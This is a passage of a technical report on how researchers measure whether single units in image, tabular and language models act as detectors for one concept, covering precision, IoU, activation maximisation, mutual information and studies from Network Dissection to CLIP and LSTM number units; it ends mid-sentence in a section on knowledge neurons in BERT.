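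Average precision is more sensitive to rarity than AUC. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses it for language models. It ranks sentences by a unit's activation and checks how close to the top the sentences about one concept come. For a unit that ranks at random, average precision is roughly the concept's share of the data, which would be 0.001 in the invented test set, compared with 0.5 for AUC.

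### Matching a feature map to part of an image

The measures described so far use one activation per image. A convolutional unit produces a whole feature map, so researchers can also test whether it responds in the right part of the image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this in *Network Dissection*, using images with mostly pixel-level labels for objects, parts, materials and colours.

For each unit, they first find the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarge the coarse feature map to the size of the image and mark every pixel where the activation reaches that threshold. Finally, they compare the marked pixels with the region labelled as, say, "lamp", adding up the pixels over all relevant images:

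intersection over union (IoU) = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of them

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. If a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the concept with the highest IoU.

Suppose a unit marks 200 pixels and a butterfly fills 450, with 50 in common. The union is 600 pixels and the IoU is 0.083, which is high enough for the unit to count as a butterfly detector. Yet three quarters of the pixels it marks are outside the butterfly, and it misses eight ninths of the butterfly. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method for accepting such weak matches, and adds that overlap can't show whether the network uses the unit for that concept.

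Part of the weakness comes from the 0.5% rule. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels and the unit marks 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even if every marked pixel belongs to the concept, so a low score doesn't always mean a poor match. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which makes the measure more convincing for comparing networks than for deciding what one unit represents.

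The method finds only concepts that somebody has labelled, and it needs a feature map, so it can't score AlexNet's element 1199.

### Synthesising an image that excites the unit

Activation maximisation does without labels or test images. As Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, explain, it begins with a random image and repeatedly changes the pixels in whichever direction raises the unit's activation. If *x* is the image, *a*(*x*) the activation and *ε* a small step size, each step is

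new *x* = *x* + *ε* × (gradient of *a* with respect to *x*)

Training a network works in a similar way, except that training changes the weights, while here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Maximising the unit's activation *a*(*x*) without further constraints usually produces a picture that looks like noise to a person. Researchers therefore maximise *a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*), where *R*(*x*) is a penalty, for instance for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. A later method uses an image generator, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures, and searches for the generator input whose picture activates the unit most. If the final picture looks like a lighthouse, the researcher concludes that the unit prefers lighthouses.

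Synthetic images can resolve some ambiguities that photographs leave open. If a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the unit could be responding to either the bird or the branch. A synthetic image may contain only one of them.

However, this method produces a picture rather than a score, and a unit that does not respond to most images of A could still produce a perfect picture of A. The picture may also show only one of the things the unit responds to. One unit in a version of AlexNet responded to both human and lion faces, and searches from different random starting images often end at similar pictures, so repeating the search may not reveal both. The picture may not be selective either. One made to excite the output unit for the hartebeest, an antelope, is likely to excite the unit for the impala too, and the impala unit's response can even be stronger. To address this, Nguyen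 and colleagues suggest maximising the unit's activation relative to the rest of its layer.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raise a more serious problem in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built networks in which activation maximisation produces arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the network processes natural images. Nobody would normally build such a network, but they also found that ordinary networks process synthetic images very differently from natural ones.

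Newer methods have not settled the matter. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed penalties may add their own biases, and argues that methods that search for a text prompt and then generate an image from it lose information. A synthetic image is probably best used as a hypothesis about a unit and tested on real images.

### Choices that change the score

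In a convolutional layer, researchers have to reduce a unit's feature map to one number before they calculate its selectivity, and the same formula can give different results depending on how they do this. Morcos and colleagues take the average, while others take the maximum. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, each map has 13 by 13 positions. If a photograph produces an activation of 100 at one position and 0 at the other 168, the maximum is 100 and the average is about 0.6. If another photograph produces an activation of 1 at every position, the maximum and the average are both 1. Averaging therefore favours textures and backgrounds over small objects.

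The measured selectivity depends just as much on the test images. Gale and colleagues left out the photographs that AlexNet misclassified. The excluded photographs of monarch butterflies might well activate a monarch unit only weakly, so the unit's true recall could be lower than they measured.

For language models, choosing the text is a larger problem, because there is no standard collection of sentences about a concept. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, looks for neurons that respond to elements of Python, such as the "for" that begins a loop. One set of prompts contains such loops, and a program generates the code around them, sampling features such as names, length and nesting at the rates found in about 250,000 Python files. A second set contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment. Wilam subtracts a neuron's mean activation on the second set from its mean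 on the first to remove the response to the word itself. Wilam then divides the result by the spread of the neuron's activations on ordinary code, because a difference of 0.5 is large for some neurons and negligible for others.

He also draws all the prompts twice to see how much the result changes by chance, and compares the result with those from shuffled labels and an untrained network. Even with these precautions, calculating the ordinary spread more coarsely changed which neurons were selected.

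Labels can be too fine or too coarse for a unit. Suppose a unit responds equally to ten breeds of dog, and the 60 images that activate it most include six of each breed. A worker would label the unit "dog" and give it a precision of 100%, but its precision would be 10% using a dataset's breed labels.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses this problem to test the measures in two ways. Both tests start with a correct label for a unit. One removes the label from half of the images that carry it, and the other adds it to random images until twice as many carry it. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases.

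Most of the 18 measures failed at least one test, generally because they work poorly for rare concepts. For the invented unit, if we remove label A from a random half of the images that have it, the selectivity index stays at 0.90 and informedness at the low threshold stays at 0.85. Neither measure distinguishes a unit for monarchs from a unit for a random half of all monarchs. If we instead add the label to 1,000 random images, precision in the top 60 stays at about 0.95.

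AUC also failed. Five measures passed both tests: IoU, the closely related F1 score, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and a form of the area under the precision-recall curve. (Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the activation, so their recall is what this report calls precision, and vice versa.) Passing is only a minimum requirement. Adding a constant to a unit's activations can change its cosine similarity score a great deal, and correlation failed when half of the test inputs were those that activated the unit most strongly, a common shortcut in work on language models.

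Finally, researchers usually report the best of many units and classes, and some will score highly by chance. If a unit's activations were drawn at random from an exponential distribution, regardless of the image, its highest-scoring class would still give it a selectivity index of about 0.4 in a dataset with 1,000 classes of ten images each. With 1,000 images per class, the index would be about 0.05. Significance tests have a similar problem. A layer of 4,096 units and 1,000 classes has about four million unit-class pairs, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 200,000 false positives if all the results were due to chance. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search shows how high the best score gets by chance alone.

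*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) measures selectivity with excess kurtosis, which requires no labels. Excess kurtosis is high for a unit whose activation is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. It works for both image and language models, but it cannot identify what the unit responds to, or whether the inputs that cause its rare strong responses have anything in common.

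### Mutual information and a search through hospital records

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that their index gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class. Mutual information does not have this problem. It measures how much a unit's response *r* reduces uncertainty about the class *c*:

*I* = sum over all *r* and *c* of P(*r*, *c*) × log₂ [P(*r*, *c*) / (P(*r*) × P(*c*))]

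Identifying which of 1,000 equally common classes an image belongs to takes about 10 bits of information. Knowing whether the invented unit is above its low threshold provides only 0.0034 bits. A unit that was on for every image in 500 of the classes and off for the rest would provide a full bit, although its selectivity index would be only 0.33. The selectivity index and mutual information can therefore rank units in opposite orders. In whole networks, Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, lowered the selectivity index of units but raised their mutual information.

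If the question is only whether an image shows A, the initial uncertainty is much smaller, about 0.011 bits, and the invented unit removes 30% of it. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) uses yes-or-no questions of this kind. It studies TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, using records from a hospital emergency department. TabPFN predicted, for example, whether a patient would die in hospital or move to intensive care within 12 hours. The concepts were standard diagnostic codes, ranging from single diagnoses to broad groups such as transport accidents.

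Knauer and Rodner treated each of the 192 numbers in the output of each of TabPFN's 12 layers as a neuron, for a total of 2,304. For every neuron and concept, they calculated the mutual information and then the share of all neurons that had at least as much for that concept. Their measure of saliency, which they call surprisal, is

surprisal = −log(that share)

The best neuron for a concept gets the maximum, log(2,304) = 7.74. Selectivity is the part of a neuron's total surprisal that belongs to one concept:

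selectivity = surprisal for the concept / sum of surprisals for all concepts

The selectivity of a neuron informative about only one concept would approach 1. With *C* concepts, a neuron would reach a selectivity of *s* or more for a given concept by chance with probability (1 − *s*)^(*C* − 1). Knauer and Rodner corrected for searching every pair of neuron and concept.

Most neurons were neither salient nor selective. The highest selectivity among the best pairs was 0.73, for a neuron in the last layer and the code group for congenital malformations. The best pair for predicting hospital admission had a selectivity of 0.62, for the transport accidents code group. These two results were statistically significant, but those for the best pairs in the other two prediction tasks were not. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells.

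Because surprisal depends only on rank, the top neuron for a concept scores 7.74 even if it carries almost no information about that concept. The neuron for congenital malformations had a surprisal of 6.13, which puts it fifth, so four other neurons were at least as informative about the same concept. It was selective, but it was not the main place where TabPFN kept that information. The significance test also assumes that concepts are independent, which diagnostic codes are not.

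The same group changed both the saliency measure and the test a few months later. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) uses mutual information itself as the saliency measure, scaled from 0 to 1. The group estimated what chance would produce by shuffling the patients' labels while keeping each patient's codes together. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective, and the best pairs now involved other concepts, including depressive episodes, heart failure and cancers. The group also used a newer version of TabPFN and selected the patients differently, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the new measure.

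Selectivity in both studies depends on how many concepts are on the list, so a selectivity of 0.73 means little without that list. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for one concept and 0.001 for each of the others. Its selectivity is 0.93 with 24 concepts and 0.23 with 1,000. Knauer and colleagues saw this effect in their results, where the 24 broad code groups had higher selectivity than the hundreds of narrower codes.

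## Do image networks contain units for single classes or objects?

Since 2011, several groups have reported hidden units for faces, lamps, dogs and Spider-Man in image networks. In 2020, Gale and colleagues tested some of the best candidates with stricter measures and found none that detected its class reliably. Both sides measured real properties of the units, and much of the disagreement is about how good a unit has to be to count as a detector.

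### A face unit learned without labels

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) investigated whether a network could develop something like a grandmother cell from unlabelled pictures. They trained a nine-layer network on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to rebuild its input from its own activations. A training penalty favoured sparse activations.

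They then tested each unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. The rest were random pictures from ImageNet, the collection that supplied AlexNet's 1,000 categories. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that classified the most images correctly. They repeated the test for human bodies and cat faces, with the same proportion of positive images.

| Images classified correctly | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
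|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

Always answering "no" would produce 13,026 mistakes on the face test. The best face unit made about 6,800, roughly half as many. The best cat unit made just over a quarter fewer mistakes than always answering "no" would.

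The face unit also kept responding when Le and colleagues shifted, resized or turned a face, although they tried this with only ten faces. All the test faces came from one collection and all the other pictures from another, so a unit could have scored above chance by responding to some difference in photographic style. A control experiment makes this unlikely to be the main explanation, because it showed that the network needed to see faces to develop a good face unit. When they removed every training frame in which a standard program found a face, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best simple filter.

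A unit that responds to faces in general could be a grandmother cell only in the loose sense. But the experiment showed that a preference for a familiar category can develop without labels.

### Lamps in a network that learned to name scenes

Zhou and colleagues studied a network with AlexNet's design, trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The photographs were labelled by scene, with no labels for the objects in them. The team concentrated on pool5, a layer that keeps the largest value from each neighbourhood of the last convolutional layer's feature maps. Workers described the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly. From these descriptions, the team found that 141 of the layer's 256 units detected objects.

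Fifteen of the units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a different type of lamp, and the people units differed in the size of the people or in what they were doing. So the network did not have one unit per kind of object, and a typical unit covered only some of the ways its object can look.

Zhou and colleagues also asked why the network had units for these objects and not others. They used 8,220 scene photographs in which people had labelled every object. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. This suggests that training produces units for objects that help with the task.

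Another experiment supports the idea that the network uses objects to recognise scenes. The team removed labelled objects from each photograph one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least, and stopped just before the network failed to recognise the scene. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom photographs and the bookcase in 96% of bookstore photographs. The team altered only the photographs, so this is evidence about the objects rather than the units.

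A second network with the same design was trained on ImageNet, whose categories include many animals. It had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs. It had fewer units for whole objects than the scene network, even though its labels named objects. Bedrooms and kitchens are largely defined by what they contain, so detecting whole objects may be more useful for telling scenes apart than for telling objects apart.

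### Class preferences and depth

Rafegas and colleagues counted class-selective units in each of the five convolutional layers of VGG-M, another network trained on ImageNet. They found almost none in the first two layers. In the third layer, about 5% of units were "quite class selective", and in the fifth more than half had a class selectivity index above 0.6. Their examples include a unit for cardoons (a thistle-like plant) in the third layer and one for ladybirds in the fifth.

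An index of 0.6 is a lenient threshold. About 20% of units in the fifth layer meet a stricter criterion, which requires that the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly come from fewer than 20 classes.

Rafegas and colleagues speculated that units with a high index belong to a localist code and units with a low index to a distributed one. The index can't support the first claim, because it ignores all images outside the top 100. ImageNet has roughly 1,200 training photographs per class, so even a perfect score covers only about 8% of them.

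They also measured colour preferences, which they found in 40% of units in the first layer, 30% in the second and about 20% in deeper layers. Some apparent class units may be responding partly to colour. A unit that responded to small, round, red things with black spots would look like a ladybird unit in ImageNet, because few other classes fit that description.

### Network Dissection and the rotation test

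To label units without asking people about each one, Bau and colleagues combined five existing image collections into a single dataset, Broden, with labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. They labelled each unit with the concept that had the highest IoU, if that IoU was above 0.04.

They checked these labels on the scene-trained AlexNet, for which they already had human-written descriptions. Raters looked at 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions.

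| Convolutional layer | Units | Units whose human description raters accepted | Share of those units whose automatic label raters also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 57 | 37% |
| Second | 256 | 126 | 56% |
| Third | 384 | 247 | 54% |
| Fourth | 384 | 258 | 59% |
| Fifth | 256 | 194 | 71% |

In the fifth layer, a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions, so the automatic labels were good but not as good as the human ones. Raters accepted the automatic labels for about 138 units, a little over half the layer. In the first layer, Broden had no label for many of the simple patterns that units responded to.

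The automatic labels in the first two layers were mainly colours and textures, while the fifth layer had more labels for objects and parts. Networks trained on scenes had more object detectors than networks trained on objects, consistent with the findings of Zhou and colleagues.

With over a thousand labels and a lenient threshold, the program might find a concept for almost anything. Earlier work had found that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as single units. If so, a "lamp unit" would be no more special than the many other directions in which a lamp pattern can appear.

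Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the layer. Suppose one unit responds to lamps with activation *a*₁ and another to dogs with activation *a*₂. A rotation of 45 degrees replaces them with

*b*₁ = (*a*₁ + *a*₂) / √2

*b*₂ = (*a*₂ − *a*₁) / √2

The first new unit responds to both lamps and dogs, while the second unit's activation rises for dogs and falls for lamps. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can recover *a*₁ as (*b*₁ − *b*₂) / √2. A network that undoes the rotation in this way classifies every photograph exactly as before.

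"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of the scene-trained AlexNet and counted how many different concepts still had a detector. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction of the layer's activation space, the number should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

This is good evidence that training lines up some concepts with individual units, and that the network's accuracy doesn't depend on this alignment. But after the rotation, units still matched about a fifth as many concepts, so a match above 0.04 is not strong evidence on its own. The test shows that the original units match labelled concepts much better than random mixtures of units do, but not how well they detect those concepts.

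### Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and writing

The units described so far respond to things that look alike. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, learned from images paired with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) reports units in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its written name.

The best-known example is unit 244 in the next-to-last layer of one version of CLIP. It responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". Goh contrasts it with a unit in InceptionV1, an older network trained on photographs. That unit responds to people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the finding, compares the Spider-Man unit with the Halle Berry neuron.

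This unit responds to a written word as well as to pictures, so it resembles a concept cell more closely than any AlexNet unit does. It also responds to real spiders and spider-themed icons, so it isn't strictly a grandmother cell for Spider-Man. Goh found a unit for the series *Friends* that responds to Jennifer Aniston, but none for her alone. The Jennifer Aniston neuron wasn't specific to her either, since it also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

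These examples show what can activate a unit. Estimating how reliably the unit detects Spider-Man also requires knowing how many pictures of him leave it inactive and how many pictures of other things activate it just as strongly. Gale and colleagues had made such measurements on older networks the year before.

### No localist units in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues measured 5,210 hidden units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers (conv5, fc6 and fc7), using the photographs the network classified correctly. None was localist. Units that looked very selective by one measure usually looked much less so by another.

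In layer fc7, 1,487 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 in their top 60 images. In layer fc6, the unit with the highest selectivity index (0.93) had a precision of 0.01 in its top 100 images. Across units, the correlation between precision and the selectivity index was 0.38. Maximum informedness had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.15 with precision, the selectivity index and recall at 95% precision.

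The index often failed to identify a single class for a unit. One unit in fc7 had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans.

The monarch butterfly unit fc6.1199 has a selectivity index of 0.92 and a precision of 0.98 on the 60 images that activate it most, so Zhou and colleagues would have called it a detector. But its recall at that threshold is under 5%.

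A different monarch unit, fc7.255, had the highest recall at perfect precision of any unit the team tested, but its recall was only 0.08. Recall at 95% precision was similarly low across the network.

Because of time constraints, Gale and colleagues tested only about 90% of the units in conv5 and around 60% of those in fc6 and fc7. A random 60% sample would miss a single localist unit about 40% of the time, and would miss all of five such units about 1% of the time. The result therefore rules out a layer full of grandmother cells for ImageNet's classes, but not one or two exceptions.

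The team looked only for units that match one of the 1,000 classes, so a unit for dogs in general, like the 15 that Zhou and colleagues reported, would fail the localist test for each of ImageNet's dog breeds.

### The 99% false alarm figure

The highest informedness that Gale and colleagues found was 0.91, for monarch unit 3290. They also report that its false alarm rate was above 99% at the best threshold. That false alarm rate appears in both the journal's accepted manuscript and the preprint, but it cannot be right as stated.

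In their methods section, they define the false alarm rate as the false positive rate, which can be at most 9% when informedness is 0.91. In their results section, they use the term for one minus precision, the share of a unit's responses that are false. That share can be much higher but can't reach 99%. At this informedness, it is largest when recall is 1 and the false positive rate is 9%. The unit would then respond to all 1,241 monarchs and about 64,827 of the 720,295 other photographs, and 98.1% of its responses would be false. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since an informedness of 0.905 would raise the limit only to 98.2%.

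The same problem affects unit fc6.1199, which has a reported informedness of 0.82 and again more than 99% false alarms. The unit had zero activation for 72 monarchs, so its recall can't exceed 94.2% at any threshold above zero, which limits false alarms to about 98.7%. Perhaps the two reported figures come from slightly different thresholds or from different sets of photographs.

The discrepancy is only about one percentage point and doesn't change the conclusion. Gale and colleagues also report that, for every unit they tested, at least 96% of the images above the threshold belonged to other classes. If that is correct, only 2% to 4% of the photographs above unit 3290's threshold showed monarchs, and the unit responded to 95% to 100% of monarchs and 4% to 9% of everything else.

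That makes it a poor monarch detector on its own, although a monarch is still 11 to 23 times as likely after a response above the threshold as before.

### Bus units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet

Gale and colleagues also tested two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, because ImageNet has three classes of bus (school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses) that they could combine. Their test set had 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so 300 of the 100,000 photographs were in a bus class.

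Here are the units with the greatest overlap with buses in each network:

| Network and training | Overlap with buses (IoU) | Mean activation for buses | Mean activation for the rest | Buses among the 100 strongest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, objects | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |

The first unit was the best match for buses in its network. On average, buses activated it about three times as strongly as other photographs did, but none of the 100 images that activated it most strongly was from a bus class. Some other kind of image must therefore activate it even more than buses do, which makes "bus detector" a misleading name for such a unit.

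The preprint lists all 49 units with a bus label in these networks. Every one was more active for buses on average, but none had more than 58 buses among its top 100 images, short of Zhou and colleagues' standard of 75%.

Gale and colleagues underrate the VGG-16 unit as a bus detector. Its top 100 photographs included 53 buses, whereas a unit whose activation was unrelated to buses would have averaged 0.3. Some of the other 47 photographs may also contain buses. ImageNet assigns one class to each photograph, so a picture of a traffic light with a bus behind it would count as an error even if the unit was responding to the bus. Bau and colleagues' dataset, which labels individual pixels, avoids this problem. Single labels don't explain the result for the GoogLeNet unit with no buses in its top 100, though, since photographs from the bus classes should have activated a bus detector at least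 as strongly as a bus in the background.

### What people see in synthesised images

Gale and colleagues also ran the first quantitative test of whether people can interpret the images that activation maximisation produces. They used an image generator to make 100 pictures for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and showed each set to five or six people from a pool of 333 volunteers. The volunteers said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. They had learned from practice examples to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture.

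| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units for which at least 80% said "yes" | Named object matched the class of the unit's strongest photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 (hidden) | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 (hidden) | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| fc8 (output) | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The last column covers only the units in the column before it. For those few hidden units, volunteers mostly agreed on what they saw, but it was usually not the object in the photograph that activated the unit most. One conv5 unit produced pictures that everyone called dogs. Its top photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was monitor.

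A picture that people can name is therefore weak evidence of a selective unit. The test also misses many units. Volunteers failed to agree that there was an object for about 40% of the units in the output layer, even though each of those units has a known class. The low figures for hidden layers probably understate how many units have a preference that people could recognise in real photographs. They also leave out units for textures and parts of objects, which the volunteers could not report.

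### The output units fail too

AlexNet's output units are a useful check on the strict measures because each one is assigned a class by design. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) measured these units' recall at perfect precision and found an average of only about 5%. The goldfinch unit, one of the most selective, reached 8.4%, about the same as the best hidden unit in the 2020 paper.

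AlexNet had classified every photograph in this test correctly, so the goldfinch unit was the most active output unit for every goldfinch photograph and no others. The unit still scores badly because the measure compares its activation across photographs, while the network compares it with the other output units on the same photograph. A photograph of another small yellow bird can activate the goldfinch unit strongly without causing a mistake, as long as it activates the correct unit more.

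The network's final step, called softmax, makes this comparison explicit. It turns the activation *a*ᵢ of each output unit into a probability:

probability of class *i* = exp(*a*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*a*ⱼ) over all classes *j*

After this step, the goldfinch unit's recall at perfect precision rises from 8.4% to 95.2%, and the average for the layer rises from about 5% to about 80%. Even then, few output units or none are localist. (The 2019 paper gives 10% in one place and none in another.)

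A low score on these measures doesn't show that a unit is useless for recognising its class. The scores still differ between layers, with the average in each hidden layer below 0.25%, around a twentieth of the average for output units before softmax. Gale and colleagues accepted in 2019 that the localist criterion was too extreme and that recall at perfect precision could underestimate selectivity. In their 2020 paper, they relied more on informedness and the proportion of false alarms.

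### What should count as a detector?

Gale and colleagues describe the choice of standard as a matter of terminology. They suggest a reasonable middle position between a slight preference and a perfect grandmother cell. A detector should have some threshold at which it responds to more than half of the members of its class (recall above 50%) and at which more than half of its responses are to that class (precision above 50%).

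The monarch unit fc6.1199 fails at both reported thresholds. At the high one it misses most monarchs, and at the low one at least 96% of its responses are false. A threshold in between might do better on both counts, but the published results don't show this directly. The unit's low recall at 95% precision makes such a threshold less likely, though 50% precision is much easier to reach.

The middle standard includes precision, so it also depends on how common the class is. Le and colleagues' face unit could well pass it on their own test set, where 35% of the images showed faces, but would probably fail if only one image in 1,000 showed a face. Giving recall and the false positive rate separately is a better way to compare units from different studies.

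Nearly all of the positive claims hold if "detector" means a unit with a graded preference. Training produces units that are more active for faces, lamps or buses than for other things, and these preferences are more common in deeper layers. The rotation test shows that they are found more in individual units than in random mixtures of units. Gale and colleagues' own data support this, because even the worst of the bus units was more active for buses on average.

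If a unit for an object must be one that shows on its own whether the object is present, none of the hidden units that Gale and colleagues examined closely qualifies. The evidence for Zhou and colleagues' 141 object detectors is weaker than their name suggests, because the 60 images that activate a lamp unit most strongly don't show how many lamps it misses. Rafegas and colleagues' suggestion that highly class-selective units form a localist code has the same weakness, and Gale and colleagues found no such code in a very similar network.

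The CLIP units are harder to classify. Their responses to drawings and words are evidence of a kind of generality that AlexNet's units lack, but they don't show that the units are reliable. The Spider-Man unit, for example, could respond to some examples in every format and still miss most pictures of Spider-Man.

### Visual and vision-language networks compared

In *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, Lu and Wang (2025) counted preferences on a larger scale, using a method neuroscientists use to find face and word areas in the human brain. They showed 40 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes and written words to two networks, along with scrambled scenes and scrambled words as controls. The networks were ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and a version of CLIP with the same basic design.

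Lu and Wang use "neuron" for a single position in a feature map, so one unit in this report's sense contains many of their neurons. They called a neuron face-selective if its mean activation for faces was significantly higher than for each of the other five kinds of picture. In the last convolutional layer, they found these shares:

| Preferred category | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.20% | 3.78% |
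| Bodies | 1.80% | 2.50% |
| Scenes | 0.81% | 5.98% |
| Words | 1.34% | 2.69% |

If responses were random noise, far fewer than 1% of neurons would pass all five comparisons for a given category, so most of these preferences are probably real. ResNet-50's face and word neurons are another example of preferences for categories missing from the training labels, since ImageNet has no classes for faces or words.

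CLIP had a larger number of selective neurons than ResNet-50, but in many layers they had a lower selectivity index because they also responded more to the other categories. The proportion of selective neurons in ResNet-50 rose with depth and then fell in the last layers, most sharply for scenes, while the proportion in CLIP stayed higher through the last layer. ResNet-50's scene neurons were also concentrated in a few feature maps, whereas CLIP's were spread over many.

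Lu and Wang attribute these differences to learning from language. This is plausible, but the two networks also differed in their training images and objectives. A network trained on CLIP's images without the text would be a better control.

This study's standard for selectivity is closer to a graded preference than to reliable detection. With 40 pictures per category, a neuron can pass a comparison if the two mean activations differ by a little under half a standard deviation. If activations are normally distributed, a face would then produce a stronger response than a picture from the other category only about 62% of the time. The pictures also included no category of everyday objects, so a neuron classed as face-selective might respond just as strongly to clocks.

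The weaker average preferences in CLIP are consistent with Goh's findings. Goh described a few striking units in a larger version of CLIP, while Lu and Wang averaged over every neuron that passed a modest test. A network can contain a unit that responds to Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and writing even if most of its other units have only weak preferences.

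## Do language models contain neurons for single people, places or languages?

Researchers have found stronger candidates for grandmother cells in language models than in image networks. In one model, activating a single neuron is often enough to produce the right answer to a question about a famous person or place, even when the name is missing from the question. But they have mostly tested how these neurons affect a model's answers, and have rarely measured what else activates them.

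### Units for sentiment and grammatical number

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. This one was trained only to predict the next byte, usually one character, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

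Radford and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to judge sentiment from the network's activations, and noticed that it relied mostly on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone separated positive from negative IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The network also wrote favourable reviews when they fixed the unit at 1 and unfavourable ones when they fixed it at −1, although some of the unfavourable reviews included a kind sentence.

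This comparison can't show whether the other 4,095 units also carry the same information. The test is also easier than finding monarch butterflies in ImageNet, because half of the IMDB reviews are positive, while monarchs are rare enough in ImageNet to lower precision.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a recurrent network with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. They tested whether it preferred the correct verb form in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", where the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural. They then set each unit to zero in turn. Two units stood out. Zeroing unit 988 lowered accuracy only for singular subjects, and zeroing unit 776 lowered it only for plural ones.

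| Start of sentence | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy … | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars … | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| The boys near the car … | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars … | 99.0% | little change | 78.3% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and "little change" means a drop of less than 10%. No other unit consistently reduced the network's accuracy to about chance on the sentences with a misleading noun.

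Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the two units do this. The network is an LSTM, in which each unit has a memory *C* that changes with every word:

new *C* = *f* × old *C* + *i* × candidate value

Both *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1. In unit 988, a singular subject lowers *f* and raises *i*, which clears the old memory and stores the subject's grammatical number. Then *f* stays near 1 and *i* near 0 until the verb, so "cars" does not overwrite what the unit stored. The unit's output weights have opposite signs for singular and plural verbs, so the stored number favors one verb form.

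The network doesn't need either unit when the subject is right next to the verb. A classifier could also read the subject's grammatical number from the other units, but only for a few words after the subject, because those units encode the number of the most recent noun. The network therefore uses a nearly local code for number over long distances and a more distributed one over short distances.

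Lakretz and colleagues call units 776 and 988, and the sentiment unit, grandmother cells. They mean that the network codes a specific piece of information without distributing it across units. This is broader than even Bowers's loose sense, since "plural" is a property of many grammatical subjects rather than a familiar thing that a reader recognises.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues later searched BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in text, for neurons that hold facts (*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, 2021). They gave it 27,738 facts as incomplete sentences, such as "The capital of Ireland is", with about nine phrasings for each type of fact.

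For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value *a* in 20 steps and added up the effect on the probability P of the right answer. As they define it, the sum approximates

attribution = P(*a*) − P(0)

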